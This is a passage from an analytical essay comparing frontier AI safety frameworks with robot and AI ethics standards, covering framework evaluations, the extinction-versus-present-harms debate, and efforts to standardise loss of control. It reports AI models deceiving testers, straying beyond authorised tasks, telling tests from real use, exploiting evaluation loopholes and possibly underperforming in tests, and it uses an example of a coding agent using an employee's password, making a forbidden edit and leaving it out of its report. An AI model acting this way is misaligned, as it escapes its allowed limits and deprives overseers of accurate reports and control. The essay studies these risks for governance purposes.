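The incidents also involved models that were still being tested or used inside the company, while the early frameworks mostly governed what a company had to do before releasing a model. A robot maker can test a bad brake in a closed room, but testing a model with internet access can affect people outside the company, so developers have moved some of their safeguards from release to training and internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

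In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. It had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. These are propensities, which OpenAI's tracked categories don't measure, so the decision is better evidence that the company takes alignment seriously than that its capability thresholds work.

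Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps as voluntary. He also called for legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI's improvement of itself, and control over the general pace of development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published that day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both companies were asking for a rule that also binds their competitors, which a framework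 can't provide.

### Coverage side by side

The ISO column includes BS 8611, which covers most of the psychological and social hazards that ISO's robot standards leave out.

| Risk | ISO and BSI | IEEE | RRI | Frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Main subject | Yes, through fail-safe design | Yes, as accidents to investigate | Only on a catastrophic scale |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes, in a third of the 7000-series projects | Yes | No |
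| Bias | Partly, as unequal access and disrespect for cultural diversity | Yes | Yes, as justice and fairness | No |
| Deception of users | Yes | Yes, including nudging and simulated empathy | Yes | Partly, as large-scale manipulation |
| Jobs | Yes | Partly | If researchers or the public raise it | No |
| Environment | Yes | Partly, under well-being | Yes, as sustainability | No |
| Accountability | Yes, as legal responsibility | Yes | Yes | Partly, as internal roles and public reports |
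| Misuse | Yes, if foreseeable | Yes | Yes | Main subject |
| Loss of control | Mostly path deviation and failed handover | Resistance in the 2016 and 2017 drafts; fail-safe design since | Rarely | Yes, mostly resistance and sabotage |

A "yes" here means only that the documents cover the risk, whether as a requirement or as a question for researchers to ask themselves.

Misuse is the risk that all four columns have most in common, but the documents mean different things by it. Robot designers think of a carer using the robot to move a wardrobe. Frontier developers think of a group trying to make a biological weapon, and assume the group will keep looking for ways around their safeguards. The documents also differ on who might be deceived. BSI worried about a lonely person who believes a robot loves her, while frontier developers are at least as concerned about a model deceiving the engineers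 who test it.

In the last row, the frontier frameworks cover little of the failed handovers and gradual delegation that cause trouble with ordinary machines. Delegation does come up within the developers' own companies. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it relies more on Claude, until people find the work difficult to understand and control. It plans to log everything partly in response, but it also plans to have AI read the logs. None of its thresholds covers a hospital or care agency whose staff no longer know how to work without AI.

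### The case for a narrow scope

Anthropic writes in its safety policy that it wants to keep the document "focused on our most central measures" against the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than expand it to cover every obligation. Catastrophic risks here include existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social impacts, and covers additional legal duties in separate documents.

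OpenAI has a similar test. To become a tracked category, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

There are good reasons for frontier safety frameworks to cover only a few hazards. Data protection authorities already deal with privacy, and courts hear discrimination cases, but hardly anyone outside the developers was testing models for sabotage in 2023. If a framework covered 30 hazards, the staff responsible for it might spend most of their time on those that already had measurements, as happened with the ethics guidelines. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also dropped the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental issues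 of the 2025 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where Bengio and colleagues thought rigorous analysis would be especially valuable.

The criteria for including a risk are more questionable. Requiring a risk to be measurable excludes some risks because nobody has studied them enough, which is a poor reason to ignore a potential catastrophe. Gradual delegation to AI systems also fits badly with the requirement that harm be sudden or irreversible, because each step is slow and easy to undo. A company could reasonably leave delegation out of its framework every year until reversing it had become too expensive.

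The developers also choose the list themselves. Following RRI would have meant including the people who bear the risk. A patient misled by a chatbot and a person worried about her job have no way to add their concerns to a frontier framework. Nobody asked the people of Philadelphia whether two months was an acceptable time to detect a false tip.

### How good are the frameworks?

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published the most detailed evaluation of the frameworks so far. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. The criteria come from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process.

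Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The potential gain was greatest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. In risk analysis, it would have scored only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that researchers are still developing some of the methods for analysing AI risks.

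Almost all the frameworks share some weaknesses. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because they test for categories of risk they have already chosen. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The companies best known for worrying about loss of control therefore listed it as a hazard but said little about how to reduce it.

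Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and did not say who could veto a decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping a company improve its own practices than to letting outsiders hold it accountable.

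The evaluators acknowledge some of the scores' limits. They graded documents, so a company could do more or less than it promises. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and other graders might have given different marks. The benchmark is also SaferAI's own, based on a 2025 framework whose first author, Siméon Campos, helped write the evaluation. A score of 18% does not measure how safe a company is compared with an airline. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which added Risk Reports and dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

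Bengio and colleagues give another reason to doubt how effective the frameworks are. Reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, adds that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

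Even a precisely worded framework depends on tests that measure a model's real ability. A company could set a precise threshold, appoint a risk officer and promise to halt above that threshold, and score very well on SaferAI's criteria. But if its model performed below its real ability in the tests, the company could keep every promise and still release a model that exceeds the threshold.

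## Do the two communities disagree about what matters?

People can agree that discrimination and loss of control are both bad and still disagree about other things, so the split between the two communities doesn't prove that they care about different things. The split appears in their documents. Frontier safety frameworks leave out privacy and bias, and the older standards contain little about systems that resist correction. Academics are divided in the same way. The AI safety community works on keeping capable systems under control, while the AI ethics community works on fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. The two groups often argue bitterly in public.

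### Four disagreements

| Disagreement | Question | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How likely are people to lose control of an AI system? | Partly, through tests and incident reports |
| Values | Whose harms come first? | No, but it can show how much depends on the answer |
| Method | Do projected harms count, or only observed ones? | No, but a projected harm can become an observed one |
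| Authority | Who may decide which risks matter? | It can show who has had a say, but not who should |

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about the facts of the danger that one side must be fundamentally wrong. Tests of how often models evade restrictions and incident reports on how easily people regain control should reduce this disagreement but not settle it, because nobody has observed a permanent loss of control.

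The dispute over values is mostly about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its supporters argue that future people will vastly outnumber those alive today. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, reply that nobody is wronged by never coming to exist. They also point to the African ethic of ubuntu, which can permit some partiality towards people living now. This dispute matters less if loss of control is ten years away rather than a century, because most of its victims are already alive. Even then, people could still disagree about whether to start with harms to disadvantaged groups or with a danger to everyone.

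The disagreement over method continues Nordmann's critique of speculative ethics. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI beyond human control and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Many of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, and the criticism is fair to those papers. But Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026 turned AI agents working around their restrictions from a projected harm into an observed one.

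The usual labels for the two sides, "near-term" and "long-term", hide these differences. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) called for a more nuanced account of research priorities and distinguished how capable the AI systems are, when their impacts would occur, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme. AI coding agents exist today, for example, but the worst things they might do are uncertain and could be extreme.

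### The case that extinction risk is a distraction

The sharpest public dispute is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Loss of control could lead to either. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

Jecker and colleagues argue that frightening predictions attract headlines, which lead people to give a risk too much weight. Many of the predictions come from heads of AI companies, who have a financial interest in what the public worries about. Existing systems do harm that gets less attention. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. Jecker and colleagues also find it inconsistent to halt AI development over existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons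 or climate change.

The conflict of interest is real, but Jecker and colleagues overstate the industry's role when they write that tech companies produced most of the 84 ethics guidelines in the survey by Jobin and colleagues. Private companies issued only 19 of them. The neglect of nuclear weapons is also a better reason to do more about them than to do less about AI. Still, Jecker and colleagues want a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, and they recommend reducing that risk with hazard analysis and a safety culture, much as a safety engineer would.

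Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) argue in *Talking existential risk into being* that warnings about AGI could divert attention and money from existing systems to a hypothetical technology. They also think the idea of building an intelligent machine is conceptually confused, because intelligence is not a property of the matter in a brain. Even if they are right about intelligence, that would not make a machine easier to stop.

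Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

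Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about existential risk.

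This is a good answer to the claim that present harms have been forgotten, but it doesn't show how much attention they would have received otherwise. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development because of such risks. There are also signs of a shift within institutions. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026. Neither case proves that one concern displaced the other, since companies also cut staff to save money, but the report's change was at least a deliberate choice about what to cover.

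### Price's reply from risk management

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) answered the *Nature* editorial with a rule that safety engineers already follow. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack can be fatal. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. By this reasoning, someone who wants to set existential risk aside needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it.

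Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned in 1986 that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit on the risk of about one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. But AI development has no unit that corresponds to a flight, and a limit of one in 10 million per model would be very different from one in 10 million per year.

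Price responds to the common worry that such reasoning could forbid almost anything by saying that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. That seems right, and it makes the editorial's dismissive tone hard to defend. But a funder can use the rule only to decide which risks to take seriously, not how to divide a budget among them. Discrimination in medical advice is already happening, so it also meets any threshold for being taken seriously. Price accepts that money and time are limited and wants the same community to work on both kinds of risk.

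### What headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias or job losses, as it should if people can only worry about so much at once. The first and third experiments used American participants, and half of those in the second were British. Except for a control group, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, which presented AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of present harms or as beneficial. Everyone then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years and how large the impact would be.

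| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these effects are statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses, and all three are increases in concern. They are the two in the top row and the +0.18 below them. The one result that looks like distraction, the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, just misses significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the Study 3 estimate, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely. People in every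 group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, but it doesn't cover people who have read such headlines for years, or officials with a fixed number of staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, also says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could study this by tracking grants, job postings and enforcement cases before and after governments took up existential risk.

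People who worry about loss of control also have a practical reason not to neglect present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to mobilise the public, so they have both experience of the problem and a stake in the result.

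### How separate are the researchers?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the communities counts only once in the total but is included in each community's figure.

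These three percentages are exactly consistent with every author belonging to one of two groups. But by Roytburg and Miller's keyword measure, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects, so they don't fit into two separate camps. The calculation seems either to leave these people out or to assign each of them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the communities depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. The length of the co-authorship chains between researchers is better evidence of a divide. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

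The study deliberately measured co-authorship rather than citations, so it can't show whether the two communities read and use each other's work. That matters more for the content of a standard than whether they write papers together.

### Proposals for common ground

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that some actions would address both sets of concerns (Baum, 2016). *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed dividing people instead into "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is interesting, and "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Baum wanted presentist and futurist societalists to work together to change the norms of AI research, support safer designs and back policies that help in both the near and long term. Competition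 for customers now drives AI development more than curiosity does, so the new division is out of date, but the three joint projects are still relevant.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Decisions made now can limit the choices people have later. Present harms can also make larger disasters more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. Jecker and colleagues give the example of misinformation that weakens support for dealing with climate change.

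In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why, as they did for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas suggest such agreements for norms on publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from systems that covertly shape what people think. They admit that such an agreement can break down when circumstances change, or cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. It can also produce a principle too vague to commit anyone to anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", rather than a specific commitment such as a certification scheme with named tests.

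*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) argues for separating the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. It warns that otherwise we could end up managing neither short-term nor long-term risks. A company may gain from talking about extinction, which is a reason to check its claims carefully but not evidence of how likely extinction is.

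*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes treating AI safety as a continuation of ordinary technological safety, like that of aircraft or medicines. It reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorts them by the kind of risk they address. The largest group concerns noisy or unusual data, and the smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes work on corrigibility. This mix partly reflects the search terms, which included "robust", and the exclusion of online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on loss of control appears. Still, the review shows that many researchers make AI safer without taking a position on extinction.

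Each proposal would require concessions from both sides.

| Proposal | People focused on present harms would give up | People focused on loss of control would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Baum | Treating work on future AI as a rival | Treating current AI as a side issue |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | The idea that distant risks have no bearing on today's decisions | The idea that today's policies hardly matter for advanced AI |
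| Stix and Maas | Asking allies to reject longtermism | Asking allies to accept their forecasts |
| Sætra and Danaher | Using a speaker's motives as evidence against a risk | Using the size of a risk to settle political questions |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Dismissing "AI safety" as the other side's project | Existential risk as the field's defining purpose |

The concessions are small on paper, but the last one could affect money and influence, since whoever defines AI safety also affects what counts as safety spending.

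### Who sets the terms?

Lazar and Nelson object to letting the existing safety community define the subject. They consider its technical agenda inadequate and argue that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, can limit both current and potential dangers. On this view, a compromise between the two communities would fail if one had already decided what "safety" meant.

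The safety community has a narrow base. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* summarises research by Ahmed and colleagues that traces the community's culture to cybernetics and transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. These origins don't make its ideas wrong, but people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same hazards. For example, a nurse would probably notice sooner than a machine learning researcher that frontier frameworks don't address hospitals' dependence on AI.

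In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. The participants came from industry and academia, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society notes in its account that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, and that their precise role remains an open question. Deciding whether these groups should advise, vote or be able to veto a release is much harder than inviting them.

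Others think a wider definition would make matters worse. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund calls it absurd to use the same term for threats to civilisation and for a lack of diversity in generated images. Solana's tone is contemptuous, but the worry about terminology has some merit. If "safety" covers everything, a company can do the easiest part and say it is working on safety. Separate names and budgets would help, and the same people could still have a say in both.

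### The coding agent again

Suppose the failing test the coding agent had to fix was part of software for screening loan applicants. Both communities would object to the agent's use of an employee's password and would want to know what it did, who was supposed to be supervising it, and why its report left out the forbidden edit. Roytburg and Miller point out that the two fields often have different names for similar problems, with ethics researchers studying transparency and accountability and safety researchers studying interpretability and the oversight of complex systems.

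An ethics researcher would check whether the software rejects women more often than equally creditworthy men. A safety researcher would revoke the password and see whether the agent looks for another. Neither check can replace the other, because an agent can pass either one and fail the other.

Some of the remedies conflict. To catch the next use of a borrowed password, the company might record everything the agent reads and keep the logs for a year. The logs would contain employees' messages and applicants' financial details, which a privacy specialist would want to delete within days. The company could remove names and restrict access to the logs, but a slow pattern of misbehaviour might only show up in the details it had removed.

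Publishing a full account of the incident creates a similar problem. It could help applicants and regulators hold the company responsible, but it could also help attackers get around the same permissions. The company might show the details only to an independent auditor. The public would then have to trust them, and people would disagree about who should appoint the auditor.

The company may also have only one engineer to spare this month. If the company screens thousands of applicants a week and the agent has access to little beyond this program, the engineer should probably test for discrimination first. At an AI developer whose agent can edit the code that monitors it, the engineer should search for stray passwords first.

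## Can loss of control be written into a technical standard?

Without a standard to compare it with, customers have to take the software company's word for the result of any check its engineer runs on the coding agent. A standard that lets outsiders judge the result needs a definition of the property it covers, a test that other laboratories can repeat, a criterion for passing, and a checker with no stake in the outcome. Engineers have all four for a care robot's emergency stop, but only parts of each for loss of control.

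### Definition, test, pass mark and checker

The official definitions differ on how permanent a loss of control must be and whose control counts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, makes a loss of control that kills or injures someone a reportable incident but doesn't define the term. Standards writers could avoid the problem by choosing a narrower measure, such as the time between a stop command and an agent's last action.

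A laboratory could test that by giving the agent a long job that starts programs on several machines, revoking its access at a random moment, and recording when it last acts and whether any program, account or password survives. Two laboratories testing the same version of the agent in the same environment should get similar results. But the test would not show whether the agent would resist if it thought it could get away with it, which is what AI safety researchers most want to know.

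A pass mark is harder to justify. If the agent stopped within ten seconds in all 300 test runs, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below about 1%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the agent could do before someone stopped it another way. In American aviation, a public authority decides how often catastrophic failures may happen, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, whereas AI developers decide for themselves.

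Many developers instead use a moving baseline, comparing a new model's risk with that of their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original and still pass every comparison.

External assessors exist, but many have limited independence. According to Ziosi and colleagues, studies of early AI audits found that the developer often chose and paid the assessor, defined the audit's scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

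### The two management standards of 2023

ISO and IEC already have two standards on how organisations should manage AI. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894, is guidance on AI risk, so nobody can certify a company against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. That definition covers both a missed release date and an injured patient. A company could follow the guidance and still record its AI agent's use of an employee's password mainly as a threat to the company's reputation.

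A company can be certified against the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, which cover its AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run its AI work. An auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. For the coding agent, the auditor would check that the company had assessed the risks and the possible effects on people, chosen safeguards and justified any it left out, audited itself, and corrected the problems it found.

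The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the agent stops when told to. The company could therefore have held a valid certificate on the day its agent borrowed the password. Management standards in other industries work the same way. A quality management certificate covers how a factory runs its inspections but doesn't guarantee that any particular bolt is sound.

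A more specific criticism is that both standards were built for narrow AI. Ziosi and colleagues show that some of the drafters' assumptions fit general-purpose models badly. A company following 42001 has to work out whether it is a producer, provider or customer of an AI system. If it adapts a general-purpose model, connects it to its own tools and sells the resulting agent, it is all three, and it may be unclear who is supposed to notice that the agent has too much access.

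Risk managers are also supposed to set objectives early, which is difficult when people are still discovering a model's abilities after its release. The sources of risk in the older AI standards include a complex environment, hardware problems and lack of transparency. Newer rules for frontier models add the model's own capabilities and propensities, and resistance to correction depends on both.

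The European Commission objected to 42001 for a different reason. It found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard.

### Thirty-nine open problems

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a review of the literature on each of the five stages of ordinary risk management (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation). They listed 39 unsolved problems for frontier AI and who should work on them, but deliberately proposed no solutions. All but one of the problems are labelled by type.

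| Kind of problem | Number | One that bears on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lack scientific or technical consensus | 8 | How to keep tests valid as models become more capable |
| Frontier AI doesn't fit established risk management | 18 | When a safety case can justify releasing a model |
| People agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all | 12 | How to govern models that a company uses only internally |

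The list is illustrative, so the counts are only a rough guide, but they suggest that much work would remain even if the scientific questions were settled.

But some of the eight scientific problems are among the most important for a standard. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change test results, so two laboratories may disagree about the same model. Developers may also test a model with fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its users will have, and so underestimate what it can do. A more capable model may also undermine the test.

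Another of the eight covers safeguards. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how well its safeguards work and how they might fail. A brake manufacturer can look this up in years of service records. Many safeguards for AI models are too new to have a long record of use in real conditions, and a monitor that worked well on last year's model may not work on this year's.

Internal use is a problem for standards in particular, because product standards usually apply when a product reaches the market. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know very little about how companies make that decision. A standard that applied only at release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the model responsible.

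### Standards in progress

Several committees are now working on standards that bring the two traditions closer together.

| Project | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE P3395 | Approved September 2023; still in development in April 2026 | Safeguards for AI models |
| IEEE P7009.1 | Approved November 2024; still in development in January 2026 | Interventions when an autonomous system behaves anomalously |
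| IEEE P3511 | Approved December 2024 as a project | Risk management for generative AI |
| IEEE P3953 | Approved February 2026 as a project | Safety and reliability of language models |
| EN 18286 | Published July 2026; in force since October | Quality management under the EU's AI Act |
| prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026, out for comment | Risk management under the AI Act |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft of May 2026, out for comment | Logging under the AI Act |

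P3395, IEEE's project for a *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, comes closest to the chapter on artificial general intelligence that the IEEE left out in 2019. According to its project page, the standard addresses "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has the same four headings, so the argument about uncontrollable systems is back in an IEEE project.

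Turning that scope into requirements will be difficult because a race happens between companies or countries, and no laboratory can test a single model for it. According to the project page, the standard will include terminology and a strategy for reducing risk, but the page describes possible applications only in general terms. The working group's chair, Marina Cortês, has started a series of white papers to inform the standard, beginning with Cortês, Liddle and colleagues (2024), *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I*.

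The IEEE 7009 working group has a narrower task in P7009.1, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. This standard will define capabilities that help people intervene when a system in use behaves anomalously. An operator could use them on a system that resists correction as well as on one with a broken sensor. But the group will have to decide what counts as anomalous. If it means a departure from the system's usual behaviour, the definition would miss an agent that borrows passwords every day.

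IEEE plans to include "architectural layers for targeted intervention and control" in P3953, but to leave out deliberate misuse of a language model. This is almost the reverse of the frontier frameworks, whose main subject is misuse. P3511, IEEE's *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, deals with risks faced by organisations, which the European draft on risk management expressly excludes.

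The initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design* has also restarted. IEEE says it is working on a report that would replace the focus on reducing risks with a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design". The AGI committee asked for much the same in 2016, but this time engineers will need tests to check whether a system follows these principles.

### What the European drafts require

European standards matter more than most because they can give a legal advantage. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard supporting the Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 concerns how a provider organises its work.

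The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is closer to the subject of control. It follows the product-safety procedure that engineers would use for a care robot, from intended purpose and foreseeable misuse to remaining risk. Its definition of misuse includes what can result from an AI system's interaction with other AI systems. But it defines harm as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, so the coding agent's edit to a settings file would probably not count as harm.

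The draft also "does not specify acceptable risk levels", although it requires providers to set their own objective criteria for them. This is sensible for a standard that has to cover both medical software and exam grading, but it means two providers could assess the same risk in the same way, reach opposite decisions about whether to accept it, and both comply.

Work on human oversight seems to have fallen behind. CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft refers to a companion standard on "logging, transparency and human oversight", but the version of that companion sent out for comment in the same month, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging.

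All this work is for high-risk AI systems, though the Commission could go further. Article 40 of the AI Act also provides for standards on the duties of companies that make general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*).

### Safety cases

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It can be used to check a system that has no agreed pass mark. Google DeepMind already reviews safety cases before some releases.

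For the coding agent, the main claim might be that over the next three months the agent will do no damage that staff cannot undo within a day. The company could support it with four smaller claims:

1. The agent can reach only what it needs. The evidence is a list of permissions, a search for stray passwords, and a week in which hired testers tried to get further.
2. If it goes beyond its permissions, a monitor will notice within a minute. The evidence is how often the monitor caught violations that testers had staged.
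3. Someone will stop the agent within five minutes of an alert. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills.
4. The company can restore anything the agent changes. The evidence is a full recovery from backups.

When the agent finds a password in an old log, the first claim is false, and everyone can see which part of the argument has failed and what now depends on the other three claims. A reviewer can also look for assumptions that several claims share. The second and fourth claims both fail if the password gives access to the monitor's settings and the backups.

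A standards committee could prescribe how to write and review a safety argument without knowing its conclusion in advance. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, takes this approach. It requires a safety case and lists what the case must address, but sets no pass mark for how the vehicle drives.

Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed them for mature technologies, and they become less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case also can't rule out dangers that nobody thought of, so it may make people feel safer than they are.

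Safety cases have failed for much older technology than AI. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer under pressure to release a model has at least as much reason to make that assumption, so a standard should probably require someone outside the team to try to refute the safety case.

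### Slow committees, secret models and weak tests

The IEEE published the 7009 standard seven years after approving the project. At that pace, P3395 would appear in October 2030 and P7009.1 in December 2031. A committee that started today would have to guess what models will be able to do by then.

Committees can work faster when a law depends on their work. CEN-CENELEC planned to send EN 18286 out for comment in late 2025 and published it in July 2026. The risk-management standard has taken longer. Its committee started in April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, and was still drafting it in 2026.

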